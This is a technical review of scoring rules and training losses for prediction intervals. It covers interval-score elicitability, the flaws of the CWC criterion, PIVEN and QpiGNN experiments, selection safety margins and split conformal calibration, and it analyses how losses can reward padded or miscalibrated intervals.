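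Two natural conditions leave only the interval score, up to multiplying it by a positive constant or adding a term that the forecaster cannot influence. The score should not change when the interval and the outcome shift by the same amount, or when the positive and negative directions are swapped. The first condition forces the rescaling function to be a straight line, and the second forces equal penalties for misses above and below. Brehmer and Gneiting show that a condition on units can replace the one on shifts. If the score is smooth and multiplying every number by c multiplies the score by c, the interval score is again the only choice.

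*Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues, 2019) proves that no scoring rule elicits "any interval with at least 90% coverage". The proof mixes two distributions. Suppose the outcome is standard normal on calm days and normal with a standard deviation of 1.8 on stormy days. The interval from −2.58 to 2.58 covers 99% of outcomes on calm days but only 85% on stormy days, while the interval from −100 to 100 covers practically all outcomes on both.

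A rule that elicited the target would have to give both intervals the same expected score on calm days, because both are correct answers. On stormy days, it would have to give the wider interval a strictly better expected score, because only the wider one is correct. If the forecaster cannot tell which kind of day is coming and both are equally likely, each interval's expected score is the average of its expected scores on calm and stormy days, so the wider interval must score strictly better. But the narrower interval covers 92% of this mixture, so it is also correct and should tie. No rule can meet all these requirements. Even if one could, it would have to give the interval from −100 to 100 the best possible score, so it would not discourage padding.

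No scoring rule can give its best expected score to all intervals with exactly 90% coverage and only to those. Brehmer and Gneiting consider one interval that covers exactly 90% under each of two distributions, and another that covers more than 90% under the first and less under the second. Under a suitable mixture of the distributions, both intervals cover exactly 90%, so they should tie. But the second interval scores strictly worse under each distribution, so it must also score worse under the mixture.

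Fissler and colleagues show that a scorer can instead elicit the full collection of intervals with at least 90% coverage. The forecaster lists every interval that it believes qualifies. In the simplest version of their score, the forecaster loses 0.9 points for each interval it lists and gains 1 point for each one that contains the outcome, so listing an interval raises the expected score only if its coverage is above 90%. A forecaster that lists only one very wide interval misses the expected gains from the narrower intervals that qualify. But the forecaster must now report a whole curve, which gives the lowest acceptable upper end for every possible lower end.

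The shortest interval with at least 90% coverage is not elicitable either, for several practically relevant kinds of distribution. Brehmer and Gneiting illustrate the problem with two distributions. In both, 10% of outcomes are spread evenly between 2 and 5. The other 90% are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the first distribution and between 0 and 2 in the second, so these ranges are the shortest 90% intervals.

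If even one outcome in a thousand comes from the second distribution, the interval from 0 to 1 covers slightly less than 90%, and the correct answer jumps to 0 to 2. The expected score can't jump, because it changes in proportion to the second distribution's share. A rule that gives 0 to 1 the better score under the first distribution must therefore still do so when that share is tiny.

Brehmer and Gneiting extend this result to broad families of continuous distributions with gaps, and to counts such as retail sales or disease cases. They leave open whether it holds for densities that are positive everywhere, including mixtures of normal distributions. If the density is symmetric with a single peak, the shortest and equal-tailed intervals are the same, so the interval score elicits both. Their result answers the question that Askanazi and colleagues raised about losses for the shortest interval,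 and it also covers losses that depend on how far the outcome falls outside the interval.

If the scorer fixes the width in advance, forecasters can't game the hit rate by widening their intervals. A forecaster then chooses only where to place the interval, and does best by picking the one with the highest coverage, which Brehmer and Gneiting call the modal interval. They prove that counting hits is essentially the only scoring rule that elicits it. However, the width no longer shows how uncertain the forecaster is.

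### Ties for counts

When outcomes take only whole-number values, a forecaster can sometimes widen an interval without worsening its expected interval score. Brehmer and Gneiting consider an outcome that is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and a nominal coverage of 80%. At that coverage, the score adds a penalty of 10 for each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval.

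| Interval | Coverage | Width | Expected charge for misses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 80% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 to 2 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 to 3 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 to 3 | 100% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The quantiles here are not unique, so all four intervals count as equal-tailed. A forecaster can therefore report an interval containing every possible outcome without worsening its expected score. A scorer could ask for the shortest of the tied intervals, but no rule that elicits equal-tailed intervals can enforce this, because it must give every correct answer the same expected score.

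### Equal tails and skewed outcomes

For skewed outcomes, the equal-tailed interval can be much longer than the shortest one. Askanazi and colleagues use a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 10, so outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and are most likely near 0. Nominal coverage is 75%, which makes the penalty 8 per unit of distance outside the interval. They compare the shortest 75% interval with a faulty one, made by shifting both ends of the equal-tailed interval to the right. The table also includes the correct equal-tailed interval.

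| Interval | Ends | Width | Coverage | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0 to 0.129 | 0.13 | 75% | 0.29 |
| Equal-tailed, shifted | 0.023 to 0.214 | 0.19 | 70% | 0.26 |
| Equal-tailed, correct | 0.013 to 0.188 | 0.17 | 75% | 0.255 |

The faulty interval is longer than the shortest one and covers less, yet it scores better. The shortest interval misses only on the right, where the distribution has a long tail, so its average penalty for distance is high. Askanazi and colleagues object that forecasters who care only about width and coverage will lose under this score even if they do their best.

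One reply is that the scorer can ask for equal-tailed intervals. The scorer in Askanazi and colleagues' problem knows only the nominal coverage, but anyone who designs a contest or a training objective can specify which quantiles to report. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, for example, collects equal-tailed intervals at several levels, as described in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021). The drawback is that the equal-tailed interval in the beta example is about 35% longer than the shortest one.

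Another advantage of equal-tailed intervals is that squaring the endpoints of the interval for a positive outcome gives the equal-tailed interval for its square. This is generally not true of shortest intervals, so squaring the endpoints of the shortest interval for a square's side length would not generally give the shortest interval for its area. Brehmer and Gneiting recommend equal-tailed intervals for this reason and because they are elicitable.

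### Scoring the whole distribution

Askanazi and colleagues advise forecasters to publish whole distributions. A scorer can then use the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the density the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Padding the distribution spreads it out, which lowers its density where outcomes are likely and so reduces the expected score. Forecasters also don't have to choose a kind of interval, because readers can calculate any kind from the distribution.

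A set of intervals can approximate this. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* uses the weighted interval score, which combines the interval scores at several nominal levels with the absolute error of the median. Each interval score is weighted by α/2, so a unit of distance outside the interval counts equally at every level, while a unit of width adds less to the score at higher nominal coverage. With many levels, the weighted score approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard score that extends absolute error to whole distributions.

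The weighted score separates into penalties for spread, for predicting too high and for predicting too low. This helps to diagnose padding, since a padded forecast has a large penalty for spread and small penalties for the other two.

Confidence intervals do not fit this scheme as easily. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) points out that scoring a confidence interval as if it were a prediction interval swaps what is fixed and what is random. A prediction interval is already fixed when the random outcome arrives, whereas a confidence interval's endpoints vary from sample to sample while the true mean stays fixed. The paper assumes that no scoring rule elicits nontrivial confidence intervals.

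### Penalties on miscalibrated width

Rice and colleagues propose a width-calibration penalty that also charges for the errors themselves:

γr + (y − d)²/r,

where d is the centre of the interval, r is its half-width and γ sets the price of width. If the centre has a root-mean-square error of s, the expected loss is γr + s²/r. The first term rises with the half-width and the second falls, so the best half-width is s/√γ, and the loss there is 2s√γ. The best centre is the mean of the distribution, which makes s its standard deviation.

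Setting γ to 1/1.645², or about 0.37, gives 90% coverage for normal outcomes at every standard deviation. Shrinking the interval to a point does not lower the loss, because s²/r grows without limit as r approaches zero. Doubling the best half-width raises the expected loss by a quarter. Like the interval score, the loss is convex in the report, so randomising the report does not help.

Its coverage depends on the shape of the distribution. The same γ gives 95% coverage when outcomes are spread evenly over a range, and about 93% when they are exponentially distributed. For an arbitrary distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only 63%.

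Rice and colleagues also prove that a loss cannot properly elicit spread on its own. If a forecaster knows the outcome exactly, the correct spread is zero, whatever the outcome is. Zero must therefore be a best report when the outcome is certain to be A and when it is certain to be B. If A and B are equally likely, the expected loss of any report is the average of its losses in those two cases, so zero is still a best report, even though the correct spread is now positive. A useful loss therefore has to score the centre of the forecast along with its width.

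A penalty may instead depend only on the ratio of width to error. One example is |r/(1.645s) − 1|, where r is the half-width, which is zero when the half-width is right for normal errors of size s. It is zero for a half-width of 1.645 and an error of 1, and also for a half-width of 16.45 and an error of 10. A forecaster whose intervals are too wide can therefore reduce the penalty to zero by making its point forecasts worse. This loophole is derived here from the penalty's form and is not an experimental finding.

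Suppose a forecaster has normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 and reports a half-width of 3.29, twice what it needs. It can remove the penalty either by halving the width or by adding random noise with a variance of 3 to its point forecasts, which doubles the standard deviation of its errors to 2.

| Forecaster | Error | Half-width | Ratio penalty | Rice loss | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
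| Honest | 1 | 1.645 | 0 | 1.22 | 4.13 |
| Padded | 1 | 3.29 | 1 | 1.52 | 6.58 |
| Padded, with noise added | 2 | 3.29 | 0 | 2.43 | 8.25 |

The ratio penalty gives the first and last forecasters the same score. The other two losses give the last forecaster the worst score because their minimums rise with the error.

Adding a separate penalty for squared error helps only if its weight is large enough. If squared error has a weight of 1 and the ratio penalty has a weight above 1, the padded forecaster can still improve its score by adding a little noise and keeping its width the same. Narrowing the interval would improve the score more, but an optimiser may not find that change first, or another part of the objective may reward width.

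In *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, Bolin and Wallin (2019) give a more general reason for the loophole. They note that a score which stays the same when the forecast and the outcomes are both stretched must "disregard the sharpness of the forecast". Their scaled version of the CRPS divides the forecast's error by its spread, then adds a penalty based on the logarithm of the spread. Overstating the spread reduces the first part but raises the second, and honest reporting balances them. A forecaster with larger errors therefore gets a worse score, even with perfect calibration.

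### Large cases dominate the average

The interval score is in the units of the outcome. Switching from minutes to seconds multiplies every score by 60, which does not change the ranking of forecasters. But when a scorer averages over outcomes of very different sizes, the largest ones dominate. If one series has a standard deviation of 1 and another has 100, doubling the width of the honest interval for the small series adds about 2.5 to its expected score, while widening the interval for the large series by only 10% adds about 5.1. An honest interval still gives the best expected score for each series, but the penalty for widening the small one is easy to miss in the average.

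Bolin and Wallin describe the same effect for the CRPS. With two normal outcomes whose standard deviations are 0.1 and 1, the model that predicts the more variable outcome better will probably get the better average score, even if it does much worse on the other. A common response is to divide each forecaster's average score by that of a reference forecast, but Bolin and Wallin warn that the resulting skill scores are generally improper, so an honest forecast may no longer get the best expected score.

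Taking logarithms of the endpoints and outcomes before scoring avoids that problem for positive quantities, because the logarithm of a quantile is the same quantile of the log-transformed outcome. The score then measures relative errors. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* applies this to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub and finds that scores become more equal across countries and over time, and that the ranking of models changes noticeably. Researchers have also used a log-scale interval score on language models.

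Weighting relative errors equally isn't always desirable. In Bolin and Wallin's example of disease counts in counties of different sizes, it would give a person in a small county more influence on the result than a person in a large one. A health service planning hospital beds may care more about total cases.

### No guarantee of nominal coverage

The honest interval has the best expected score, but an interval can score well without having the right coverage. In the weather simulation, a forecaster that knows the day's state but reports a half-width of 1 covers 68% of outcomes. It scores 5.33, which is better than the 5.83 scored by the climatological forecaster, whose coverage is correct. A user who needs 90% coverage still has to check the hit rate.

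Training on the score can also miss the coverage target if the model is wrong. Suppose a model makes the interval for each drive proportional to the length of the route, and training can adjust only the ratio. If the easy drives have routes three times as long as the hard ones, the model gives the widest intervals to the drives that need them least. The best ratio training can find, the one with the lowest average score, covers practically all the easy drives but only 60% of the hard ones, so overall coverage is 80%. Raising the ratio further would add more to the score by widening the easy drives' intervals than it would take off on the hard drives.

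Small samples cause a coverage shortfall even when the model is right. If a forecaster chooses one fixed interval to minimise the average 90% interval score on ten past outcomes, the best choice runs from the smallest outcome to the largest. That interval contains all ten past outcomes but, on average, only 9/11 (about 82%) of new ones. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) studies this kind of shortfall in quantile regression, which fits each endpoint with the pinball loss. The interval score is 2/α times the sum of the two endpoints' pinball losses.

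*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) adds a multiplier to the interval score to penalise undercoverage more heavily. The multiplier applies when the hit rate falls below the nominal coverage by more than a margin for sampling noise. With 100 test cases and a 90% target, it applies below a hit rate of about 85%. At a hit rate of 75%, the multiplier is about 2.2, so each unit of distance between the interval and an outcome outside it adds about 45 to the score instead of 20.

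Schweizer and colleagues use this score to choose between forecasting methods. Using it as a training objective would bring back some of the incentive to pad intervals. Even an honest forecaster sometimes falls below the threshold by chance, and the multiplier can only increase the penalty for misses. Intervals slightly wider than the honest ones would therefore have the best expected score.

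## Experiments: neural networks trained with width terms

A neural network can learn to forecast intervals directly, with one output for each end of the interval. Training adjusts its weights to lower a loss based on hit rate and width. *Large width penalization for neural network-based prediction interval estimation* (2024) describes a high hit rate and narrow intervals as conflicting goals. Without the width term, a network could meet any coverage target by outputting the whole number line, as *Tight Prediction Intervals Using Expanded Interval Minimization* (2018) points out.

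The theory of these losses describes the best possible report. Experiments can turn out quite differently, because a real network starts from random weights, learns from limited data and may never reach the minimum of its loss.

### The coverage width-based criterion

Abbas Khosravi and colleagues published an early method of this kind in 2011. Its loss is the coverage width-based criterion (CWC), which Kabir, Khosravi and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training*, write as

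CWC = W × (1 + γ × e^(η × (target − hit rate))).

W is the average width divided by the range of the outcomes in the data. The switch γ is 1 if the hit rate is below the target and 0 otherwise, and η is 50. Lower scores are better.

With a 90% target, intervals with W = 0.30 and a hit rate of 89% score 0.30 × (1 + e^0.5) = 0.79. Intervals that reach 90% score only their width. A network at 89% can therefore improve its score by making its intervals up to 2.6 times as wide, as long as this raises the hit rate to 90%. If the outcomes are normally distributed, making the intervals 3% wider would be enough.

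Training would settle on the 3% if it could measure coverage exactly, but sampling noise favours wider intervals here too, as it does under a simple shortfall penalty. With batches of 100 normal outcomes, the exponential penalty on batches that fall short by chance raises the average score of intervals with true 90% coverage to 4.3 times W. Widening these intervals by a fifth raises coverage to 95% and lowers the average score to about 1.2 times the original W.

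The other fault is that W multiplies the whole expression, so an interval of zero width scores 0, the best possible score, even though it never contains the outcome. Kabir and colleagues write that training with the original criterion often ended at zero width. Gradual changes lead there only from intervals that already cover less than about 2% of outcomes (1/η), because above that level widening improves the score. But Kabir and colleagues train their networks by simulated annealing, which tries random changes to the weights and sometimes accepts a worse result. This search can jump to zero width from intervals with higher coverage.

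### A critique from wind forecasting

Khosravi and colleagues used CWC both to train networks and to compare forecasting methods, including methods for wind power. Pinson and Tastu (2014) objected in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”* that CWC is not a proper scoring rule, so forecasters can improve their scores without improving their forecasts.

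In Pinson and Tastu's example, outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and cluster near the two ends, with density 12(x − ½)². The correct equal-tailed 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983. It meets the coverage target, so its CWC equals its width, 0.966. They compare this interval with the forecasts of a forecaster that reports the full range from 0 to 1 nine times in ten and the single point 0.5 otherwise. This forecaster also covers 90% of outcomes, but its average width is only 0.90, so it gets the better score.

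The interval score reverses this ranking. The correct interval has an expected score of 0.98. The mixture has a worse expected score, 1.65, because the outcome is on average 0.375 away from the single point.

This trick beats the honest interval only when that interval is almost as wide as the full range. For normal outcomes with a range of six standard deviations, the mixture would have an average width of 5.4 standard deviations, against 3.29 for the honest interval. Even where the trick fails, CWC depends only on average width and the overall hit rate, so a network can still improve its score by undercovering hard-to-predict cases.

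Kabir and colleagues describe how a network whose loss contains only hit rate and width often keeps its intervals narrow in critical situations and misses the outcome by a large distance. One such situation is a sudden rise or fall in wind power, when operators most need the forecast. The network still meets the overall target because it covers the calmer periods.

### Repairs to the criterion

In their reply, Khosravi and Nahavandi (2014), in *Closure to the Discussion of “Prediction Intervals for Short-Term Wind Farm Generation Forecasts”*, analysed how CWC had affected their intervals and discussed alternatives. Kabir and colleagues describe two later versions of the criterion. One adds the penalty to the width instead of multiplying them:

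W + γ × e^(η × (target − hit rate)).

The other also subtracts 1 from the exponential, so the penalty rises from zero as the hit rate falls below the target. The table gives scores for five sets of intervals for normal outcomes.

| Intervals | W | Hit rate | Original | Added penalty | Continuous penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single points | 0 | 0% | 0 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| One point short | 0.30 | 89% | 0.79 | 1.95 | 0.95 |
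| On target | 0.31 | 90% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Heavily padded | 0.75 | 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Full range | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding the penalty fixes the zero-width fault. But the penalty jumps from 0 to 1 just below the target, which equals the width term for an interval that spans the whole range. Intervals that fall one percentage point short of the target therefore score worse than intervals that contain no information. The continuous version removes this jump, but heavily padded intervals still score better than intervals with 89% coverage.

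Neither version resolves Pinson and Tastu's objection. Both reduce to the average width when the hit rate meets the target, so the mixture of full ranges and single points still scores 0.90 against 0.966.

Kabir and colleagues propose a loss with three parts:

W + ρ × D + β × (target + δ − hit rate)².

D is the average distance by which missed outcomes fall outside their intervals, again divided by the range. The squared term penalises hit rates that are too high as well as too low. This matters in training because hit rates hovered near 100% under losses that did not penalise overshoot. The margin δ, 0.2 percentage points at a 90% target, allows for differences between training and test data.

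They trained at least 500 networks with each of five losses to forecast British wind power five minutes ahead. The table gives the average results at a 90% target for the networks that produced usable intervals. All average hit rates were between 90.1% and 90.3%. The last column is an approximate interval score, calculated from the average width, miss rate and miss distance.

| Loss | Width (% of range) | Spread of hit rates between networks (points) | Miss distance (% of range) | Approximate interval score |
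|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CWC | 4.61 | 2.61 | 2.08 | 8.7 |
| Width, plus miss distance when below target | 4.82 | 4.61 | 1.02 | 6.8 |
| Width, miss distance and squared coverage error | 6.01 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 7.1 |
| Interval score plus coverage error | 6.87 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 7.6 |
| Width, distance from centre and coverage | 7.36 | 1.51 | 1.56 | 10.4 |

The original CWC gives the narrowest intervals at nearly the same hit rate, so it would win a comparison on those two measures. But the values it misses lie the farthest outside its intervals, and it ranks fourth on the interval score. The loss in the second row scores best on average, but its hit rates vary so much between networks that anyone who trains only one could easily get 85% instead of 90%. Kabir and colleagues' loss, in the third row, is much more consistent. About 85% of the networks trained with it stayed above the nominal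 coverage, compared with fewer than 70% for the other losses.

### How outliers make width cheap

Dividing the width by the range of the data allows comparison between datasets with different units. In the original CWC, this division multiplies every score by the same factor, so it doesn't change which intervals score best. When width and coverage are separate terms, however, the range determines how heavily width is penalised relative to poor coverage.

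Suppose a commuter's drives have a standard deviation of 5 minutes and a range of 30 minutes. Widening an interval from 15 to 30 minutes adds 0.5 to W. If one drive in a blizzard then increases the range to 300 minutes, the same widening adds only 0.05. The coverage penalty has not changed, so the width penalty for padding is now ten times smaller relative to it.

The effect is largest when the loss combines a fixed penalty per unit of width with a fixed reward for each hit. If the penalty is set to give 90% coverage before the blizzard, the best interval is 16 minutes wide. After the blizzard, it is 27 minutes wide and covers 99% of ordinary drives. Adding a penalty for exceeding the coverage target limits this effect, because it pulls coverage back towards 90% even when the width penalty is weak.

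Dividing by a measure that outliers barely affect is safer. In a record of 1,000 drives, the blizzard increases the range tenfold and roughly doubles the standard deviation, but it hardly changes the interquartile range, the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles.

### The quality-driven loss and PIVEN

Gradient training needs a loss that changes smoothly with the network's weights. The hit rate does not, because moving an endpoint slightly usually leaves every hit and miss as it was. Simhavev, Katz and Rokach (2020), in *PIVEN*, note that the 2011 method could not use gradient training for this reason. Tim Pearce and colleagues solved this problem in 2018 with their quality-driven loss, and PIVEN builds on it. The interval part of PIVEN's loss is

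captured width + λ√n × max(0, target − hit rate)²,

where n is the number of cases in a training batch and λ is 15 by default.

The captured width is the average width of only those intervals that contained their outcome. Narrowing an interval that missed would reduce the ordinary average width but could move the interval further from the outcome. Leaving missed intervals out of the average removes the incentive to narrow them. It also stops Pinson and Tastu's mixture from beating the honest interval on width, because the mixture's single points no longer lower the average. The mixture's captured width is 1, compared with 0.966 for the honest interval.

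Minimising the captured width does not prevent a network from shifting coverage from hard cases to easy ones. In the earlier example of easy and hard drives, it gives almost the same split as minimising the average width.

PIVEN makes the hit rate smooth by replacing each hit or miss with a number between 0 and 1 that changes rapidly near the endpoints. With the default setting in the synthetic experiments, an outcome 0.1 units outside the interval counts as about one ten-millionth of a hit. A miss that far out gives training almost no signal about which way to move the endpoint, so a network that starts with very narrow intervals may have trouble widening them.

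PIVEN addresses this with a third output, which sets the network's best single guess at a point between the interval's two ends. A separate loss term penalises the guess's error, so the network learns from every case, including those the interval missed. The guess can also lie off-centre, which suits skewed outcomes. But this term does not penalise width, because a good guess can lie inside a very wide interval.

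Simhayev and colleagues report that their method, PIVEN, produced intervals 5% to 17% narrower than those of competing methods on ten standard tabular datasets and two collections of images. PIVEN trains several networks, averages their interval endpoints, and moves each average outward in proportion to how much the networks disagree. This step widens the intervals after training, so the loss does not penalise the added width.

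### What the weight λ hides

Because the loss squares the shortfall in coverage, falling just below the target adds almost nothing to the penalty. Narrowing the interval still reduces the width term by the usual amount, so the interval that minimises the loss has coverage below the target.

How far coverage falls short of the target depends on more than λ. The table shows the best fixed-width interval for normal outcomes under PIVEN's interval loss, with a 95% target and λ = 15.

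| Standard deviation of the outcome | Batch size | Coverage of the best interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 91% |
| 1 | 400 | 93% |
| 0.3 | 100 | 94% |

None of these intervals reaches the 95% coverage specified in the formula. Quadrupling the batch size raises coverage by more than a percentage point, although the user would probably change it only to speed up training. The standard deviation matters for the same reason as in the linear blend.

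*Dual Accuracy-Quality-Driven Neural Network for Prediction Interval Generation* replaces the fixed weight λ with a coefficient that adjusts during training, much like changing a Lagrange multiplier until coverage meets its target. The user no longer has to guess λ, but the adjustment still relies on coverage measured on a limited number of cases.

### QpiGNN: training with and without a width term

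*Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks* (Park, Song and Lim, 2026) tested what happens when the width term is removed. Its system, QpiGNN, is a graph neural network, which makes a prediction for each point in a network using information from neighbouring points. For example, it can predict a county's unemployment rate from data on that county and the counties around it.

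QpiGNN has one output for the centre of the interval and another for its half-width. Its loss is

(hit rate − target)² + average miss distance + λ × average width.

The miss distance is zero for every outcome inside its interval. Park and colleagues used a 90% coverage target on nine synthetic and ten real datasets. They tried λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, and tuned λ separately for each dataset with Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses earlier results to choose the next value. The tuned values ranged from 0.19 to 0.50. Five were exactly 0.5000, which suggests the search had reached its upper limit.

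The table gives hit rate and average width for six datasets. The results without a width term come from a separate set of runs.

| Dataset | No width term | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | Tuned λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (synthetic) | 100%, 1.24 | 98%, 0.93 | 89%, 0.30 | 90%, 0.30 |
| Education | 100%, 1.12 | 99%, 0.90 | 99%, 0.57 | 99%, 0.59 |
| Unemployment | 100%, 1.12 | 100%, 0.93 | 100%, 0.74 | 100%, 0.73 |
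| Twitch | 100%, 1.17 | 98%, 0.54 | 59%, 0.08 | 94%, 0.36 |
| Chameleon | 100%, 1.01 | 98%, 0.40 | 51%, 0.03 | 96%, 0.23 |
| Squirrel | 100%, 1.06 | 99%, 0.47 | 73%, 0.07 | 96%, 0.18 |

Without the width term, hit rates were between 97% and 100% on all 19 datasets, and average widths were between 1.01 and 1.30. Park and colleagues also trained a network only on the error of its central prediction, so no part of the loss controlled its intervals. Those intervals had an average width of 1.00, slightly narrower than the intervals trained for coverage without the width term.

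This happened even though the loss penalises coverage above the target. At a hit rate of 100%, the penalty is (1.00 − 0.90)² = 0.01, but the published algorithm counts hits and misses as whole numbers, so small changes in width leave the penalty unchanged. The miss distance is already zero, so the loss has no gradient that would narrow the intervals.

With only the width term, the intervals collapsed to an average width of at most 0.02, and on most datasets they missed every outcome. In the same set of runs, the full loss with λ = 0.5 avoided both collapsed and excessively wide intervals, and reached 90% coverage on 14 of the 19 datasets.

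The same λ did not work on every dataset. With λ at 0.5, the network covered only about half of the outcomes on Chameleon, a dataset built from Wikipedia pages, but all of them on the unemployment data. On one synthetic graph, coverage stayed at 96% or more until λ reached about 0.5, and then coverage and width both fell rapidly. A user who raises λ to remove padding might see little change at first and then lose coverage suddenly.

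Tuning prevented the worst undercoverage but left intervals wider than necessary. On the ten real datasets, the tuned networks had coverage of 93% to 100%. On the unemployment data, a competing method reached 90% with an average width of 0.38, about half of QpiGNN's 0.73. Park and colleagues report that QpiGNN has 22% higher coverage and 50% narrower intervals than the competing methods on average. The higher coverage is only partly a strength, because coverage above 90% is not an improvement if the user asked for 90%.

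The published loss does not explain this padding. At 90% coverage or more, adding one unit of width reduces the average miss distance by at most 0.05, so widening further does not lower the loss at any λ above 0.05. On the Basic dataset with λ = 0.1, the width and coverage terms add up to 0.099 for the network's intervals. With the same λ, they would add up to about 0.030 for the narrower intervals from the λ = 0.5 network, and the miss distance would add very little. The trained network was therefore far from the minimum of its loss. Park and colleagues acknowledge that precise control of coverage remains difficult.

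Penalising squared width instead of width usually gave wider intervals. On one synthetic dataset, the average width rose from 0.48 to 0.94, but the hit rate fell from 98% to 17% because the network put the intervals in the wrong place.

Their additional evaluation measures include a version of CWC, 12 years after Pinson and Tastu's critique. It still multiplies width by the coverage term, so intervals of zero width score 0, the best possible score. It also uses η = 10 and doesn't switch the penalty off at the 90% target, so the penalty keeps falling as coverage rises above 90%. For normal outcomes, the best non-zero width under this measure gives about 94% coverage.

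### Lucky candidates and a safety margin

Training usually produces many candidate networks, with different values of λ or different starting weights. Choosing the one with the narrowest intervals among those that reach the target hit rate on held-out cases favours networks whose hit rate on those cases was high by chance.

With 50 held-out cases, the standard error of a 90% hit rate is √(0.9 × 0.1/50), or about 4 percentage points. A network whose true coverage is 85% has a 22% chance of passing by hitting at least 45 of the 50. If there are 20 such networks with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 99%. For normal outcomes, the passing network's intervals are about 12% narrower than intervals with true 90% coverage, so it beats every candidate with that coverage. Similar networks tend to miss the same cases, which reduces the problem in practice but does not remove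 it. The same problem can arise when a search repeatedly recalibrates on one set of cases.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Regression*, minimise average width subject to a hit rate of at least 1 − α + t, where t is a safety margin for sampling error. If t is too small, true coverage may fall short of 1 − α, and if it is too large, the intervals are wider than necessary.

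Their method sets the margin from the data in three steps. It first measures each candidate's hit rate on held-out cases and how strongly the candidates' hits and misses are correlated. It then estimates how far the luckiest candidate's hit rate is likely to exceed its true coverage. Finally, it raises the required hit rate by that amount and chooses the narrowest candidate that still passes. The margin for each candidate is

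q × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of its hits and misses, n is the number of held-out cases and q grows with the number of candidates. At 90% confidence, q is 1.28 for one candidate and about 2.56 for 20 independent ones.

In the example with 50 cases and 20 candidates, a network would now have to hit at least 49. The chance that at least one of the 85% networks passes drops from 99% to about 6%. But a network with 95% true coverage, more than the user asked for, would also fail most of the time. With 1,000 cases, the required hit rate is only about 92%, which requires much less padding.

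Chen and colleagues tested this on three synthetic and five real datasets with a 95% coverage target. They trained networks with different penalties for misses, then compared three ways of choosing between them: no margin, the margin above, and a single margin for all candidates. Each entry shows the share of 50 trials in which the chosen network reached the target on test data, followed by its average interval width.

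| Dataset | No margin | Margin for each candidate | Common margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic 1 | 0%, 0.22 | 100%, 0.30 | 100%, 0.30 |
| Synthetic 3 | 4%, 1.99 | 100%, 2.18 | 100%, 3.16 |
| Concrete strength | 28%, 1.61 | 86%, 2.38 | 96%, 2.64 |
| Building energy use | 44%, 0.23 | 62%, 0.40 | 100%, 0.56 |
| Wine quality | 0%, 1.82 | 74%, 2.16 | 98%, 2.65 |

Across all eight datasets, the networks chosen without a margin reached the target in an average of 36% of trials. The individual margins raised this to 88%, and the common margin to 99%. On the third synthetic dataset, intervals only 9% wider raised the success rate from 4% to 100%.

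The synthetic results are the most reliable because each test used 3,000 cases, which makes the standard error of the test hit rate 0.4 percentage points. The test sets from real data were much smaller. The yacht set had about 62 cases, so even a network with exactly 95% true coverage would often appear to miss the target.

The small held-out sets also help explain why the individual margins worked less well on real data. For building energy use, Chen and colleagues had only about 77 cases for choosing a network. A candidate whose intervals happened to contain all 77 would have an estimated standard deviation of zero, and therefore no margin. The common margin does not shrink in this way, which makes it safer for small samples, but its intervals were 41% wider on this dataset.

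## Experiments: recalibration on held-out data, and a trick that still beats it

Chen and colleagues use held-out cases to choose between trained networks, whereas conformal prediction uses them to set the width of the intervals. In the most common version, split conformal prediction, the developer trains the model only once, and the held-out cases form the calibration set.

### Setting the width from past errors

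Suppose a model predicts the commuter's drive times, and the commuter has kept 19 drives out of its training. A 90% interval takes four steps:

1. Predict each of the 19 drives and record the absolute error.
2. Sort the errors. In minutes, they might be 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2, 1.6, 1.9, 2.3, 2.8, 3.1, 3.5, 4.0, 4.4, 5.1, 5.7, 6.2, 7.0, 7.9, 9.0 and 14.0.
3. Add one to the number of errors, multiply by the nominal coverage and round up. Here 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest error, 9.0 minutes.
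4. Report each new prediction plus or minus 9 minutes. If the model predicts 32 minutes, the interval is 23 to 41.

The guarantee requires the new drive to be exchangeable with the 19 held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the 20 drives is equally likely. The new drive's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors. The interval contains the new drive time if that error is among the 18 smallest, which has probability 18/20.

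This argument doesn't depend on how good the model is. A poor model has larger errors and gets wider intervals, but coverage stays at 90%. With fewer than nine held-out drives, the required rank is higher than the number of errors, so the interval has to be the whole number line.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new drives. *Replicable Conformal Prediction*, by Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis (2026), uses the exact distribution of coverage across calibration sets. The standard deviation of coverage is about 6.5 percentage points with 19 calibration cases and about 0.9 with 1,000.

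### Why padding no longer pays

Some models produce their own intervals, which the calibration step then adjusts. In conformalized quantile regression, the error is how far the outcome lies outside the model's interval, and it is negative if the outcome lies inside. Calibration moves both ends outward by the threshold, or inward if the threshold is negative. If a network pads each end by 10 minutes, every error and the threshold drop by 10 minutes, so the final interval is the same as without the padding.

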